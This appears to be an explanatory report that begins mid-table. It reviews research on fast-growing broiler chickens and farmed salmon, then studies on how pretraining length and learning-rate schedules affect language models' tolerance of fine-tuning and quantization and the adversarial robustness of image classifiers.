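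|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same age, about 46 days | 2.86 kg | 351 seconds | 1.91 kg | 490 seconds |
| Lower target weight | 1.73 kg | 500 seconds | 1.91 kg | 490 seconds |
| Higher target weight | 2.83 kg | 350 seconds | 2.78 kg | 480 seconds |

While the birds were still light, the conventional strains stood for as long as the slowest-growing ones. When both groups weighed about 2.8 kg, the conventional birds stood for over two minutes less, so weight alone doesn't explain the difference. The slowest-growing birds took two more weeks to reach that weight, which gave them longer to develop.

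The team's companion paper, also titled *In pursuit of a better broiler* (2022), casts doubt on weaker bones as the explanation. The researchers removed the birds' shinbones and measured the force needed to break them. At the lower target weight, the groups did not differ significantly. At 48 days, the conventional birds had the strongest bones, which broke at about 364 newtons compared with 271 in the slowest-growing strains. Relative to body weight, though, the conventional birds' bones were weaker, at 112 newtons per kilogram compared with 134.

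The conventional birds' bones were also short and narrow for the weight they carried. Santos and colleagues concluded that differences in the birds' proportions explained their movement better than differences in bone strength did. They credited the bones' strength to breeding companies, which have included skeletal health in their selection for about 25 years.

A Danish study from August 2026 is harder to reconcile with the idea that fast growth ruins legs. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* (Al-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,508 broilers that had died or been put down after their first week on eight farms. Some were Ross 308 kept at one of two densities, and others were Rustic Gold, a slower-growing strain. Mortality was about 2% in every group. Leg disorders were found in 12% of the dead Rustic Gold birds and in 7.7% and 10.5% of the dead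 birds in the two Ross groups, but the differences were not statistically significant.

This result deserves weight, but a study of dead birds misses most lame ones, because they survive to slaughter. If the sample was representative, multiplying each group's death rate by its share of leg disorders suggests that about two birds in every thousand died with a leg disorder, and far more broilers than that are lame when they reach slaughter. The strains also differed less in growth rate than the fastest and slowest strains in the Guelph trial. Rustic Gold gains about 47 to 51 g a day and Ross 308 about 62 to 63 g.

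About 34% of the dead Ross 308 birds had suffered circulatory collapse with an enlarged heart, compared with 20% of the dead Rustic Gold birds. But the slower-growing Rustic Gold birds had more kidney disease, which the researchers couldn't explain. Rustic Gold birds also lived a week longer on average before slaughter and were raised on different farms, so breed is only one possible cause of any of these differences.

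### Resource allocation theory

Why should fast growth harm anything else? Resource allocation theory, which animal scientists took from the study of evolution, gives a general answer. Rauw (2012), in *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, sets it out in detail. In outline it goes like this:

1. An animal can take in only so much energy and protein in a day.
2. It uses them for growth, reproduction, movement and upkeep, which includes fighting disease, and stores any surplus.
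3. Whatever it uses for one purpose is no longer available for the others.
4. In the wild, natural selection favours a division that leaves the animal able to cope with a range of conditions.
5. A breeder who keeps only the fastest-growing animals favours those that put more into growth.
6. Unless their intake rises enough to cover the extra growth, such animals have less left for everything else.

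Fighting disease uses a lot of energy. Rauw cites estimates that a fever raises an animal's energy use by 7 to 15% for each degree Celsius. In one experiment, house sparrows used 29% more energy at rest after an injection that activated part of their immune system.

The last step is the weak point, because breeders have also increased the birds' appetite. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong compared the general problem to household spending in 1986. A family that spends more on its house has less for a car, yet families with big houses often have expensive cars too, because they have more money. Similarly, an animal that eats more can grow faster and still have as much left for its other needs.

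A slow-growing bird might get 100 units of energy a day from its food and use 40 for upkeep and 60 for growth, while a fast-growing bird gets 130 and uses 45 for upkeep and 85 for growth. Both do well until an infection cuts their appetite by a fifth and adds 15 units to each bird's upkeep. The slow bird then has 80 units and needs 55 to stay alive and fight the infection, which leaves 25 for growth. The fast bird has 104 and needs 60, which leaves 44.

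On these figures, the fast-growing bird is no worse off, provided its growth slows. If it keeps using 85 units for growth, it has only 19 left for other needs that total 60. Much therefore depends on which use of energy the bird cuts when food is short, and a breeder who has selected for growth under good conditions may have changed that without noticing.

Breeders have also selected for leanness, so birds have less stored fat to live on. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* (2025) reports that the body fat of broilers' parent birds has fallen by about half in 30 years.

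Rauw warns that researchers may find no trade-off if food is plentiful, if the two functions don't draw on the same resources, or if they measure the wrong part of the immune system. That makes the theory harder to refute, since its supporters can explain away a negative result. The theory is most useful when it leads to a prediction about particular birds under a particular stress.

### Does fast growth weaken resistance to disease?

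Breeding experiments give the theory some support. In 2011 Peter van der Most and colleagues combined results from experiments in which researchers had selected poultry for either faster growth or stronger immune responses. Selecting for growth weakened immune function overall, but selecting for immune function did not consistently slow growth.

Competition for energy could explain why breeding for growth harms immunity more than breeding for immunity harms growth, because growing takes far more energy than maintaining an immune system. A small increase in growth could then use up energy that would make a large difference to immunity, while a stronger immune system would hardly reduce the bird's weight. If so, breeders could restore resistance without giving up much growth.

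Immunity also has several components, which can change in different directions. In 2003 Cheema, Qureshi and Havenstein compared a commercial broiler of 2001 with the line preserved from 1957. The modern bird had weaker antibody responses, but its inflammatory responses were stronger, as were those of the cells that attack infections directly. Measuring antibodies alone would have suggested that immunity had simply declined.

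The strength of an immune response in a laboratory test is only an indirect measure of how well a bird copes with disease. In *Does selection for growth rate in broilers affect their resistance and tolerance*, Sakkas, Oikeh and colleagues (2018) infected birds with Eimeria maxima, a common gut parasite that damages the intestine and suppresses appetite, so a bird eats less when it needs more food. They expected the fast-growing birds to keep putting energy into growth and to suffer as a result.

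The experiment used 288 male chicks, half from the Ross 308 line and half from a line that grows about 25% more slowly. At 13 days old, each chick received either water, 2,500 parasite eggs or 7,000 parasite eggs. The researchers then measured resistance by how much the parasite multiplied in the gut, and tolerance by how much growth the birds lost.

The fast-growing and slow-growing birds coped equally well with the infection. Six days after infection, the two lines had almost the same amount of parasite DNA in their intestines. Over the 13 days after infection, infected fast-growing birds gained 88 g a day, compared with 100 g for uninfected ones. Infected slow-growing birds gained about 62 g a day, compared with 71 g. Growth was therefore roughly 12% lower in both lines, so the fast-growing birds had not maintained their growth at the expense of their defences.

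This is direct evidence against a general loss of resistance, though it covers only one parasite, and the two lines had the same ancestry on their fathers' side. One of the nine authors worked for Aviagen, the company that breeds Ross birds. Together with van der Most's results, the study suggests that selection for growth can weaken immune function but doesn't always, and that a weaker immune response in a test doesn't necessarily mean a sicker bird.

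### Speed or the breeding goal

Critics of modern broilers usually blame the birds' health problems on fast growth. Breeding companies tend to answer that the problems came from selecting for too few traits, and that they have since corrected this. Farmers would have to raise slower-growing birds if the critics are right, but if the companies are right, breeders could keep the fast growth and select for leg health as well.

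It is hard to separate the effects of fast growth from those of weight, because a bird's weight depends on how fast it has grown and for how long. If researchers compare fast-growing and slow-growing birds at the same age, the fast-growing birds are heavier, but if they wait until the weights match, the slow-growing birds are older and their skeletons have had more time to develop. Breeds also differ in shape and temperament, which further complicates the comparison.

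Researchers can separate the effects of growth speed from those of breeding by feeding birds of the same strain differently. In 1999 Guosheng Su, Poul Sørensen and Steve Kestin reported that feeding broilers in separate meals reduced leg weakness more effectively than restricting their food early in life. In 2004 Brian Williams and colleagues compared fast-growing birds allowed to eat freely with birds of the same strain on limited food. The birds on limited food grew more slowly and had denser, less porous leg bones. Breeding can't explain these differences, so fast growth itself must cause some of the harm, although a change in feeding can also affect how much a bird moves.

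Male broilers grow faster than females of the same breed. In Dixon's study, males averaged 2.58 kg and females 2.21 kg, and about 43% of males had a gait score of 3, compared with 7% of females. Males and females differ in more than growth, so this is weaker evidence than the feeding experiments, but it supports the same conclusion.

Breeders can also point to Dixon's results. The three fast breeds grew at almost the same rate, between 62.6 and 63.5 g a day. The researchers culled 3% and 4% of the birds for lameness in two of them, but only 0.2% in the third, less than the 1% in the slow breed. The third breed also needed the least feed for each kilogram it gained. Breeds that grow at similar rates can evidently differ considerably in leg health, depending on what a company has bred for.

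The companies' own records support them too. In 2012, Dinanda Kapell and colleagues, some of them at Aviagen, published 25 years of data on three of the company's breeding lines. Leg defects had become less common while growth rates kept rising. Genes for high body weight tended to come with genes for leg defects, but the link was weak enough for breeders to increase weight and reduce defects at the same time.

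A simple calculation shows how that is possible. Suppose a breeder keeps the fastest-growing tenth of a flock as parents, and the correlation between genes for growth and genes for leg defects is 0.2. If the breeder can judge the birds' genes perfectly and selects only for growth, the next generation's growth rises by about 1.75 standard deviations (a measure of how much birds normally vary), and its tendency to leg defects rises by 0.35. Suppose the breeder instead scores each bird on both traits, counting leg defects against it with half the weight of growth, and keeps the top-scoring tenth. Growth then rises by 1.54, which is 12% less, and the tendency to leg defects falls by 0.51.

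Real breeders can't see genes this clearly and have dozens of traits to consider, so they will do less well. But the principle holds as long as growth and leg health are not tightly linked. Breeders who cared only about growth would have damaged the birds' legs even though they could have avoided it.

However, legs that have improved may still not be good. Even in the best of Dixon's fast-growing breeds, 26% of birds had a gait score of 3 or more, compared with 10% in the slow-growing breed. Better breeding can reduce the harm that comes with a given growth rate, but so far it hasn't eliminated it. Companies rarely publish comparisons of their own breeds, so outsiders can't check how much of the problem remains.

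Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare of broilers on farm*, an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, list selection for fast growth among the major hazards to broilers, along with crowding, wet litter and poor lighting. They recommend both limiting growth to 50 g a day and breeding sturdier birds, with particular attention to legs, hearts and mortality.

Breeding companies have a serious argument that fast growth lowers feed costs. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* (2018) estimates that a bird taking 56 days to reach 2.2 kg would need 27% more feed energy than a current fast bird. The same analysis gives less support for breeding even faster birds. If breeders pushed growth to its apparent biological limit, broilers would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner and save 8% of their feed energy.

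### Why the costs stay hidden

A farmer can measure a broiler's growth every week by weighing it. Many of the harms of fast growth take longer to appear, and most broilers don't live long enough to show them. Farmers in the European Union usually slaughter broilers at 28 to 42 days, while a chicken's skeleton, according to Santos and colleagues, matures at 23 to 27 weeks.

Even within those few weeks, health problems become more common as the birds grow. Dixon scored the birds' gait at an average weight of 2.2 kg and again at 2.5 kg, which the fast breeds reached three days later and the slow one six days later. Across all the breeds, the share with a score of 3 rose from 16% to 35%. Among the dead birds in Denmark, Al-Saeedi and colleagues found leg disorders in 9% of those under 18 days old and in 16.5% of those aged 28 days or more. The share with fluid in the belly, a sign of heart failure,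 rose from 3.4% to 12.7%.

Broilers slaughtered at five weeks are spared any problem that would have appeared at ten, but breeding for fast growth also harms their parents in a way that inspecting the broilers would not reveal. The parents carry much the same genes for growth but have to live for more than 60 weeks and produce eggs. If they ate freely, they would grow too heavy to stay healthy and breed well, so while they are growing up, farmers give them as little as a third of what they would choose to eat. Dixon describes these birds as physically healthy but constantly hungry.

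Other weaknesses appear only when the bird is under strain. By the end of the parasite experiment, infected birds were growing at normal rates again. But when Sakkas and colleagues tested their shinbones, those of birds given the higher dose broke at 174 newtons per kilogram of body weight, compared with 215 in uninfected birds. The bones had not kept up with the growth of the rest of the body. This happened in both the slow and fast lines, so it is not evidence that breeding caused the weakness, but it does show that normal growth can hide one.

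Thin air has a similar effect on the heart. More muscle needs more oxygen, so the heart has to push more blood through the lungs. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* explains that the muscles of modern broilers have outgrown the organs that supply them. At high altitude each breath brings in less oxygen, so the heart has to work even harder. If pressure in the lungs rises too far, the right side of the heart fails and fluid collects in the belly. The same bird might have coped at sea level, and *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* notes that fast growth doesn't always cause heart failure.

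Fast and slow breeds can differ even when the birds are not ill or short of oxygen. Baxter and colleagues filmed ordinary behaviour on the floor of the broiler houses, where food and water are close by and few birds have any reason to jump. They found no significant difference between the breeds in how much the birds sat, walked or preened. The difference was large on the raised perches, where an average of 16 slow birds were using each perch at any time, compared with fewer than four fast ones. The slow birds also succeeded in 93% of their attempts to get onto a perch, compared with 75% for the fast birds.

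Farmed salmon have a defect that is even harder to see, in the small ear stones that fish use to hear and keep their balance. These stones are normally made of aragonite, a dense mineral, but in many farmed salmon they are partly vaterite, a lighter and more brittle form of the same substance. In 2017 Tormey Reimer and colleagues reported that the fastest-growing salmon were about three times as likely to have the deformity as the slowest-growing fish of the same age.

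The team compared fish that differed in breeding, diet and hours of light, and found that the affected groups had fast growth in common. This is one of the clearer cases in which fast growth itself causes harm, whether it comes from a fish's genes or from the way a farmer keeps it. The deformity can't be reversed. How much hearing the fish lose is less certain, because the team's earlier estimate came from a model of how the stones move.

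Nobody can see an ear stone without cutting the fish open, and a deaf salmon in a sea cage still eats and puts on weight. Hatcheries also raise young salmon to release into rivers, where a fish that can't hear well may be slower to notice a predator.

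## How the length of pretraining affects a model's tolerance of later changes

Researchers have tested whether shorter pretraining makes a model less tolerant of changes to its weights by making the same changes to models at different stages of pretraining. In some experiments the length of pretraining made little difference, and in most of the others the models pretrained for longer were less tolerant.

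Tolerance of later changes matters for almost every model, including those whose weights stay private. Post-training changes the pretrained weights, and many developers then quantize the result to make it cheaper to run.

### Catastrophic overtraining

The Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six of these checkpoints to follow instructions, the last of them taken after about 3 trillion tokens. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates (step sizes) and kept the best.

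The base OLMo-1B model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the answers, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so pretraining beyond that point had not improved the final fine-tuned model.

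This effect is called catastrophic overtraining, though the loss is only two or three percent. The weakness is hidden at first because the 3-trillion-token version scores highest before fine-tuning, and the problem appears only afterward. In this case, however, the weakness came with more training rather than less.

The effect depends on the task and the size of the model. When the researchers fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about pictures, scores on that task kept rising with longer pretraining, while scores on some general tasks fell. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they found no harm from pretraining on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the harm in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If that ratio determines when the harm starts, which is a guess, it would start at about 17 trillion tokens in the larger model.

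The OLMo-1B checkpoints also come from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differ in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens. They used a separate run for each length and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run.

They then added random noise to the finished weights:

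θ̃ = θ + ε

Here θ is the list of the model's weights and ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The researchers scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's initial weights, so a model trained for longer got no more noise than one trained briefly. They judged the damage by the rise in perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text.

Longer pretraining lowered the perplexity of the untouched models, but it also steadily increased the damage from a given amount of noise. The extra damage outweighed the improvement only in the longest runs, so perplexity after noise first fell and then rose as pretraining got longer. With more noise, it began rising after fewer tokens.

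Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped, but not always. On four of the six tasks shown in detail, the longest-trained models were still worse at predicting general text, and on two they were worse at the task itself. These runs were extreme, though, since training a 30-million-parameter model on 128 billion tokens uses over 200 times the usual ratio of text to parameters.

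Springer and colleagues also proved that the U-shape must occur in a very simple network made of two matrices multiplied together. This network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from largest to smallest. Learning a pattern of size σ removes σ² of error but also adds 2dγ²σ, because the noise can disturb that pattern too. Here d is the number of inputs and γ is the strength of the noise. Once the remaining patterns are smaller than 2dγ², learning another one adds more error than it removes.

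Suppose there are four patterns, of sizes 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and 2dγ² is 0.5. The table leaves out a constant that is the same in every row.

| Patterns learned | Error without noise | Error added by noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.20 | 0 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The network should learn all four patterns when there is no noise, but with noise it does best if training stops after two. If the noise were half as strong, 2dγ² would be 0.125 and even the smallest pattern would be worth learning. The proof shows how more training can do harm, but language models are far more complicated than this network, so it doesn't show that more training must harm them in practice.

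*The Butterfly Effect* (2025), by another team, reports a similar contrast using a different method. The researchers slightly disturbed a fine-tuning run and measured how far the result ended up from that of an undisturbed run. Longer pretraining made small image models more stable under this test but made language models less stable, both in the MultiBERT family and in OLMo. The effect of longer pretraining may therefore depend on the kind of network.

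### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Developers usually begin pretraining with a high learning rate and lower it later (learning-rate decay). A high rate makes quick progress but keeps overshooting the lowest points of the error surface, while a low rate lets the model settle into one. In a cosine schedule, the rate falls gradually over almost the whole run. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it stays constant for most of the run and falls only near the end, so researchers can tell whether a change in the model came with more training text or with the decay.

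Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute models' lower tolerance of later changes to learning rate decay. Their explanation depends on sharpness, or how steeply a model's error rises when its weights move slightly. Formally, sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error, and it measures the curvature in the direction where the error surface curves most. A sharp model is at the bottom of a narrow ravine in that surface rather than on the floor of a wide valley.

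The learning rate limits how sharp a model can become. Suppose the error along one direction is ½hx², where x is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature. The slope is hx, so a step with learning rate η moves the model from x to (1 − ηh)x. The model gets closer to the bottom only if h is less than 2/η, which is similar to the limit on step size in Hardt, Recht and Singer's proof.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on curvature is 20. In a ravine with curvature 15, each step halves the model's distance from the bottom, while in one with curvature 25, each step multiplies that distance by 1.5. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 raises the limit to 200, so the model can settle in much narrower ravines.

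In experiments with simple training methods, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. This limit may not apply exactly to language models, which train on small random batches of text with a method that adjusts the step for each weight. Rofin and colleagues use the limit to predict that sharpness will rise when the learning rate falls.

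Nobody can easily compute the Hessian of a model with billions of weights, so they used an estimate:

estimated sharpness(θ) = average of D(p_{θ+ε}(x), p_θ(x))

Here p_θ(x) is the model's set of predictions for a text x, and p_{θ+ε}(x) is its set of predictions after adding a tiny amount of random noise to the weights. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. The average runs over about 4,000 texts and ten draws of noise. On a 14-million-parameter model, which was small enough to check, the estimate rose and fell with the true sharpness.

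This estimate is very similar to Springer's noise test, so using sharpness to explain why noise does more damage would be almost circular. The evidence on timing and fine-tuning is more useful. Estimated sharpness rose during pretraining in all five models Rofin and colleagues examined. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had constant learning rates for most of their runs. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat during that period and climbed steeply once the learning rate began to decay.

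The researchers then fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining for 500 steps each. Fine-tuning suddenly cost SmolLM3 more of its general ability at the checkpoint where the pretraining learning rate had started to fall. It also moved the model's internal representations of text further from those of the untuned model. Trillions of tokens of pretraining at a constant learning rate had not had that effect.

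Rofin and colleagues directly tested whether learning rate decay causes sharpness. They continued pretraining SmolLM3 from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the second half. They expected sharpness to rise in the run with the decay, but it was about the same in both and even fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different training text affected the result, and they don't claim to have proved that decay causes sharpness.

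Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the causal link in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models from the start, keeping the data and training length the same, and either lowered the learning rate or held it constant to the end. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, those trained with decay ended up about two to three times as sharp as those trained without it. The team defined sharpness as the sum of the curvatures in all directions rather than the largest curvature, but both measures responded to decay in the same way.

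They also fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions, trying a wide range of learning rates for each. For each measure, the table compares the model without decay to the best of six decayed models. A positive number means a worse model in the error column and a better one in the score columns.

| Model without decay | Prediction error before fine-tuning | Benchmark score before fine-tuning | Benchmark score after fine-tuning |
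|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

Models trained without any decay finished ahead in all six comparisons. A difference of 0.3 points could easily be luck, but the models without decay led by 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 points in the three comparisons that added an intermediate stage of training on selected data. A developer who tested only the untuned models would have chosen one with decay each time and ended up with a slightly worse assistant.

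Learning-rate decay can't fully account for Springer's results, because all the small models in the controlled runs had the same decay to zero and the longer-trained ones were still more sensitive. However, the decay was spread over all of training, so longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of more text from that of a longer decay.

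### Quantization

Quantization is a simpler change than fine-tuning because it involves no further training. It rounds each weight to one of a small set of values, 16 if weights are stored in 4 bits and eight if they are stored in 3. If longer pretraining makes models sensitive to small weight changes, rounding should hurt models more the longer they were pretrained.

Two papers from November 2024 seemed to confirm this. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that quantization did more damage to models trained on more data, and concluded that extra data could eventually make a quantized model worse. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied over 1,500 quantized checkpoints of models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the damage in six models from an open family called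 Pythia:

increase in error = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight. By this formula, doubling the number of training tokens increases the damage by about 44%, and doubling the number of parameters reduces it by about 15%. Going from 4 bits per weight to 3 makes the damage nearly five times as large. Ouyang and colleagues projected that 2-bit and 3-bit storage would severely damage models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

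Their explanation was that weights change a lot early in training and very little later, so rounding moves a well-trained model's weights outside the narrow range in which they recently varied. But weights also change less when the learning rate is lower, and in the Pythia runs the learning rate fell as the token count rose.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) separated the effect of training length from that of the learning rate. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit quantization rose quickly at the start of training, then stayed fairly flat for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate fell, the damage rose sharply, well above any earlier level. In the OLMo 2 models, the damage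 grew slowly while the learning rate fell slowly, then rose sharply during a final steep decay.

The team also trained models with 160 million parameters on about 12 billion to 100 billion tokens, each with its own learning-rate decay. Quantization damaged all of them by similar amounts, even though the longest run used about eight times as many tokens as the shortest.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated Kumar's experiment with a cosine schedule and also found that the damage grew with the amount of data. When they used a constant learning rate with a late decay, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and didn't grow at all in a 160-million-parameter model. This is good evidence that the learning-rate schedule produced much of the pattern reported in 2024. It doesn't rule out an effect of length in very small models, such as Springer's, that are trained on very large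 amounts of text.

Later stages of training also affect how well a model tolerates quantization. In SmolLM3, training on longer documents made 3-bit quantization less damaging, but a stage meant to add reasoning ability made it much more damaging. Fine-tuning on instructions and on people's preferences then reduced the damage. Two models with identical pretraining could therefore differ considerably in their tolerance by the time they are released.

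### Making models more tolerant

If sharpness causes the harm, developers should be able to limit the harm by reducing sharpness, without shortening pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of reducing sharpness in more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. The team includes several of the researchers who first described catastrophic overtraining.

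Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization, takes each training step in two parts. It first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest and measures the slope there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them using that slope. In a narrow valley, the slope a short distance up the side is steep, so the update pushes the model towards wider valleys.

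In models with 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised an ordinary model's error on general text by 0.5. The error of a model trained with the new method rose by only 0.1, or 80% less, when it was fine-tuned to the same performance on code. The new method's advantage was larger for longer runs.

Models trained with the new method learn slightly more slowly, so they might have been more tolerant only because they had learned less. Watts and colleagues checked this by comparing models with equal error before fine-tuning. The ones trained with the new method still kept more of their general ability, so a model doesn't have to be less capable to be more tolerant.

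Each step takes about twice as much computation, which would be a serious drawback for a developer in a hurry. Using the method only during the learning-rate decay, which was 10% of the run, kept most of the benefit and added about 10% to the total computation. The researchers then tried a similar late stage on OLMo-2-1B, an existing model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, for another 50 billion tokens.

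| Later change to OLMo-2-1B | Reduction in lost general ability |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on mathematics (MetaMath) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics (StackMathQA) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions (Tülu 3) | 35% |
| 4-bit quantization | 40% |

Before these changes, the two versions had nearly the same average benchmark score, 42.9 with the new method and 43.2 without it. The method did not help when the researchers fine-tuned the model on texts about music, and they don't know why.

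Two methods that need less compute, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter learning-rate decay, also helped the small models. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest error before fine-tuning, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, left the model best able to withstand fine-tuning.

Researchers still disagree about how fully sharpness explains the damage. For a small change to the weights, the added error should be about half the curvature in the direction of the change, multiplied by the square of the distance moved. Springer and colleagues found that large changes did much more damage than this formula predicts, while Watts and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually did less damage than predicted. The two groups used different models and fine-tuning data. Both results suggest that curvature is a reliable guide only for small changes.

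Averaging checkpoints is another option, and it needs almost no extra training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the weights of the five most recent checkpoints of a model trained at a constant learning rate. At full precision, the averaged model was better than a single checkpoint but not as good as one finished with a learning-rate decay. After 3-bit quantization, it was better than all the versions with a decay. A developer with no time for a decay could average checkpoints instead if customers will run the model at low precision.

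### Three ways to end a run

Suppose a developer plans to pretrain on 10 trillion tokens, with a constant learning rate for the first 9 trillion and a decay over the last 1 trillion. After a rival's announcement, it has time for only 5 trillion. The developer can either keep the learning rate constant for all 5 trillion tokens or start the decay at 4.5 trillion and finish it at 5 trillion. The table compares these two runs and the original plan.

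| Comparison | Quality before later changes | Tolerance of later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short run without decay against short run with decay | Worse; measured at 1 and 8 billion parameters | Better; measured by fine-tuning at 1 and 8 billion parameters |
| Short run with decay against long run with decay | Worse; measured at many sizes | Equal or better; measured up to 160 million parameters, inferred for larger models |
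| Short run without decay against long run with decay | Worse; inferred from the two rows above | Better; measured in checkpoints of SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters |

The shorter run is not less tolerant in any of these comparisons. It produces a lower-quality model, which ordinary benchmarks can detect before release. The evidence on fine-tuning and quantization therefore goes against the claim that shorter pretraining leaves a hidden fragility in the weights.

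A model from a shorter run may tolerate later changes better and still be worse after them, and users care about the final quality. A longer-trained model that starts 5 points ahead and loses 3 is still better than a shorter-trained one that loses 1. At equal length, Yano's models without decay started behind those with decay and finished ahead, but a developer who halves the run also gives up whatever the model would have learned from the other 5 trillion tokens. None of these experiments compares a short run without decay and a long run with decay after both have had full post-training. The closest is OLMo-1B, where the earlier checkpoint did better, but its learning rate had already partly fallen and it had trained on only 23% fewer tokens.

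The developer could also release different versions for different users. The version with learning rate decay would better serve people who run the model as it is. Yano and colleagues recommend releasing a model without decay for people who intend to fine-tune it. If the learning rate is constant for most of the run, the developer can offer both versions by saving a copy just before the decay begins.

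## Whether longer training makes models resist altered and hostile inputs

Users give models inputs that developers did not foresee, and a few users alter inputs on purpose to make a model fail. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers, because they can measure exactly how far an altered photograph differs from the original. In these models, longer ordinary training adds little resistance to attack. Training on photographs altered to fool the model adds much more, but continuing it too long loses some of that gain. One way of speeding up this training can leave a model with almost no resistance, even as its scores on simpler tests improve.

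### Ordinary training

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tested eight image models, seven of which had learned from unlabelled photographs. Two of the seven, SwAV and MoCoV3, had public checkpoints from several stages of training.

The researchers attacked the checkpoints by either altering each photograph separately or adding one fixed pattern to all of them. With more epochs (passes through the training data), the models kept getting better at recognising unaltered photographs, but their accuracy on separately altered ones rose by only about 1%. Accuracy under the fixed patterns rose more once training passed 100 epochs, from 33% to 40% in SwAV and from 41% to 48% in MoCoV3.

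A developer who stopped at 100 epochs would therefore have given up about seven points against one kind of attack. Part of that difference probably comes from the general gain in accuracy, since a model that recognises more photographs normally will tend to recognise more under attack too. The design of the training mattered more than its length. The first version of MoCo lost 77% of its accuracy to fixed patterns and the second lost 39%, which Çağatan and colleagues credit mainly to an extra component in the network.

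Robustness might still appear much later in training than these checkpoints. In grokking, a network fits its training data almost perfectly, trains on with no visible progress, and only much later does well on new data. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports a similar delay in resistance to attacks. A small image classifier, ResNet18, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, began to resist attacks after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it classified attacked photographs almost as well as unaltered ones.

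This "delayed robustness" would be strong evidence that rushing training leaves hidden weaknesses, because a developer who stopped when accuracy levelled off would miss the robustness and see no difference in the ordinary test score. But the effect disappeared or came much later when the network included batch normalization, a common step that rescales the values passing between layers.

Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, repeated the experiments and traced most of the effect to a fault in the measurement. The attack in question calculates which small changes to a photograph would raise the model's error fastest. With two classes, the error on a correctly classified photograph is

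error = log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the lead of the right class's score over the wrong one's. When m is large, the slope of this error is about e^(−m) in size. Very long training keeps widening the lead. At m = 10 the slope is about 0.00005, which is small but still usable, because the attack needs only its direction. At m = 110 it is about 10⁻⁴⁸, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, so the model seems to resist it.

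When van den Beemt and colleagues used stronger attacks, including one that corrects for the rounding, ResNets trained for a million steps had almost no accuracy left. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, switching to 64-bit arithmetic removed the effect. In networks trained with a different error measure, the effect came from a common training method whose steps grew too large late in the run.

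Some of the digit networks kept a little resistance even to the stronger attacks, and the team can only guess why. The team also didn't retest a small language model in which Humayun and colleagues had reported the effect. But for image classifiers of the usual design, there is no longer good reason to expect longer training alone to produce robustness.

Some theoretical work also supports this. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studied a simplified relative of today's language models on artificial data. The paper proves that ordinary training never gives this model the best possible resistance to attacks, even with unlimited training tasks and examples, but that training on attacked inputs can.

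### Adversarial training

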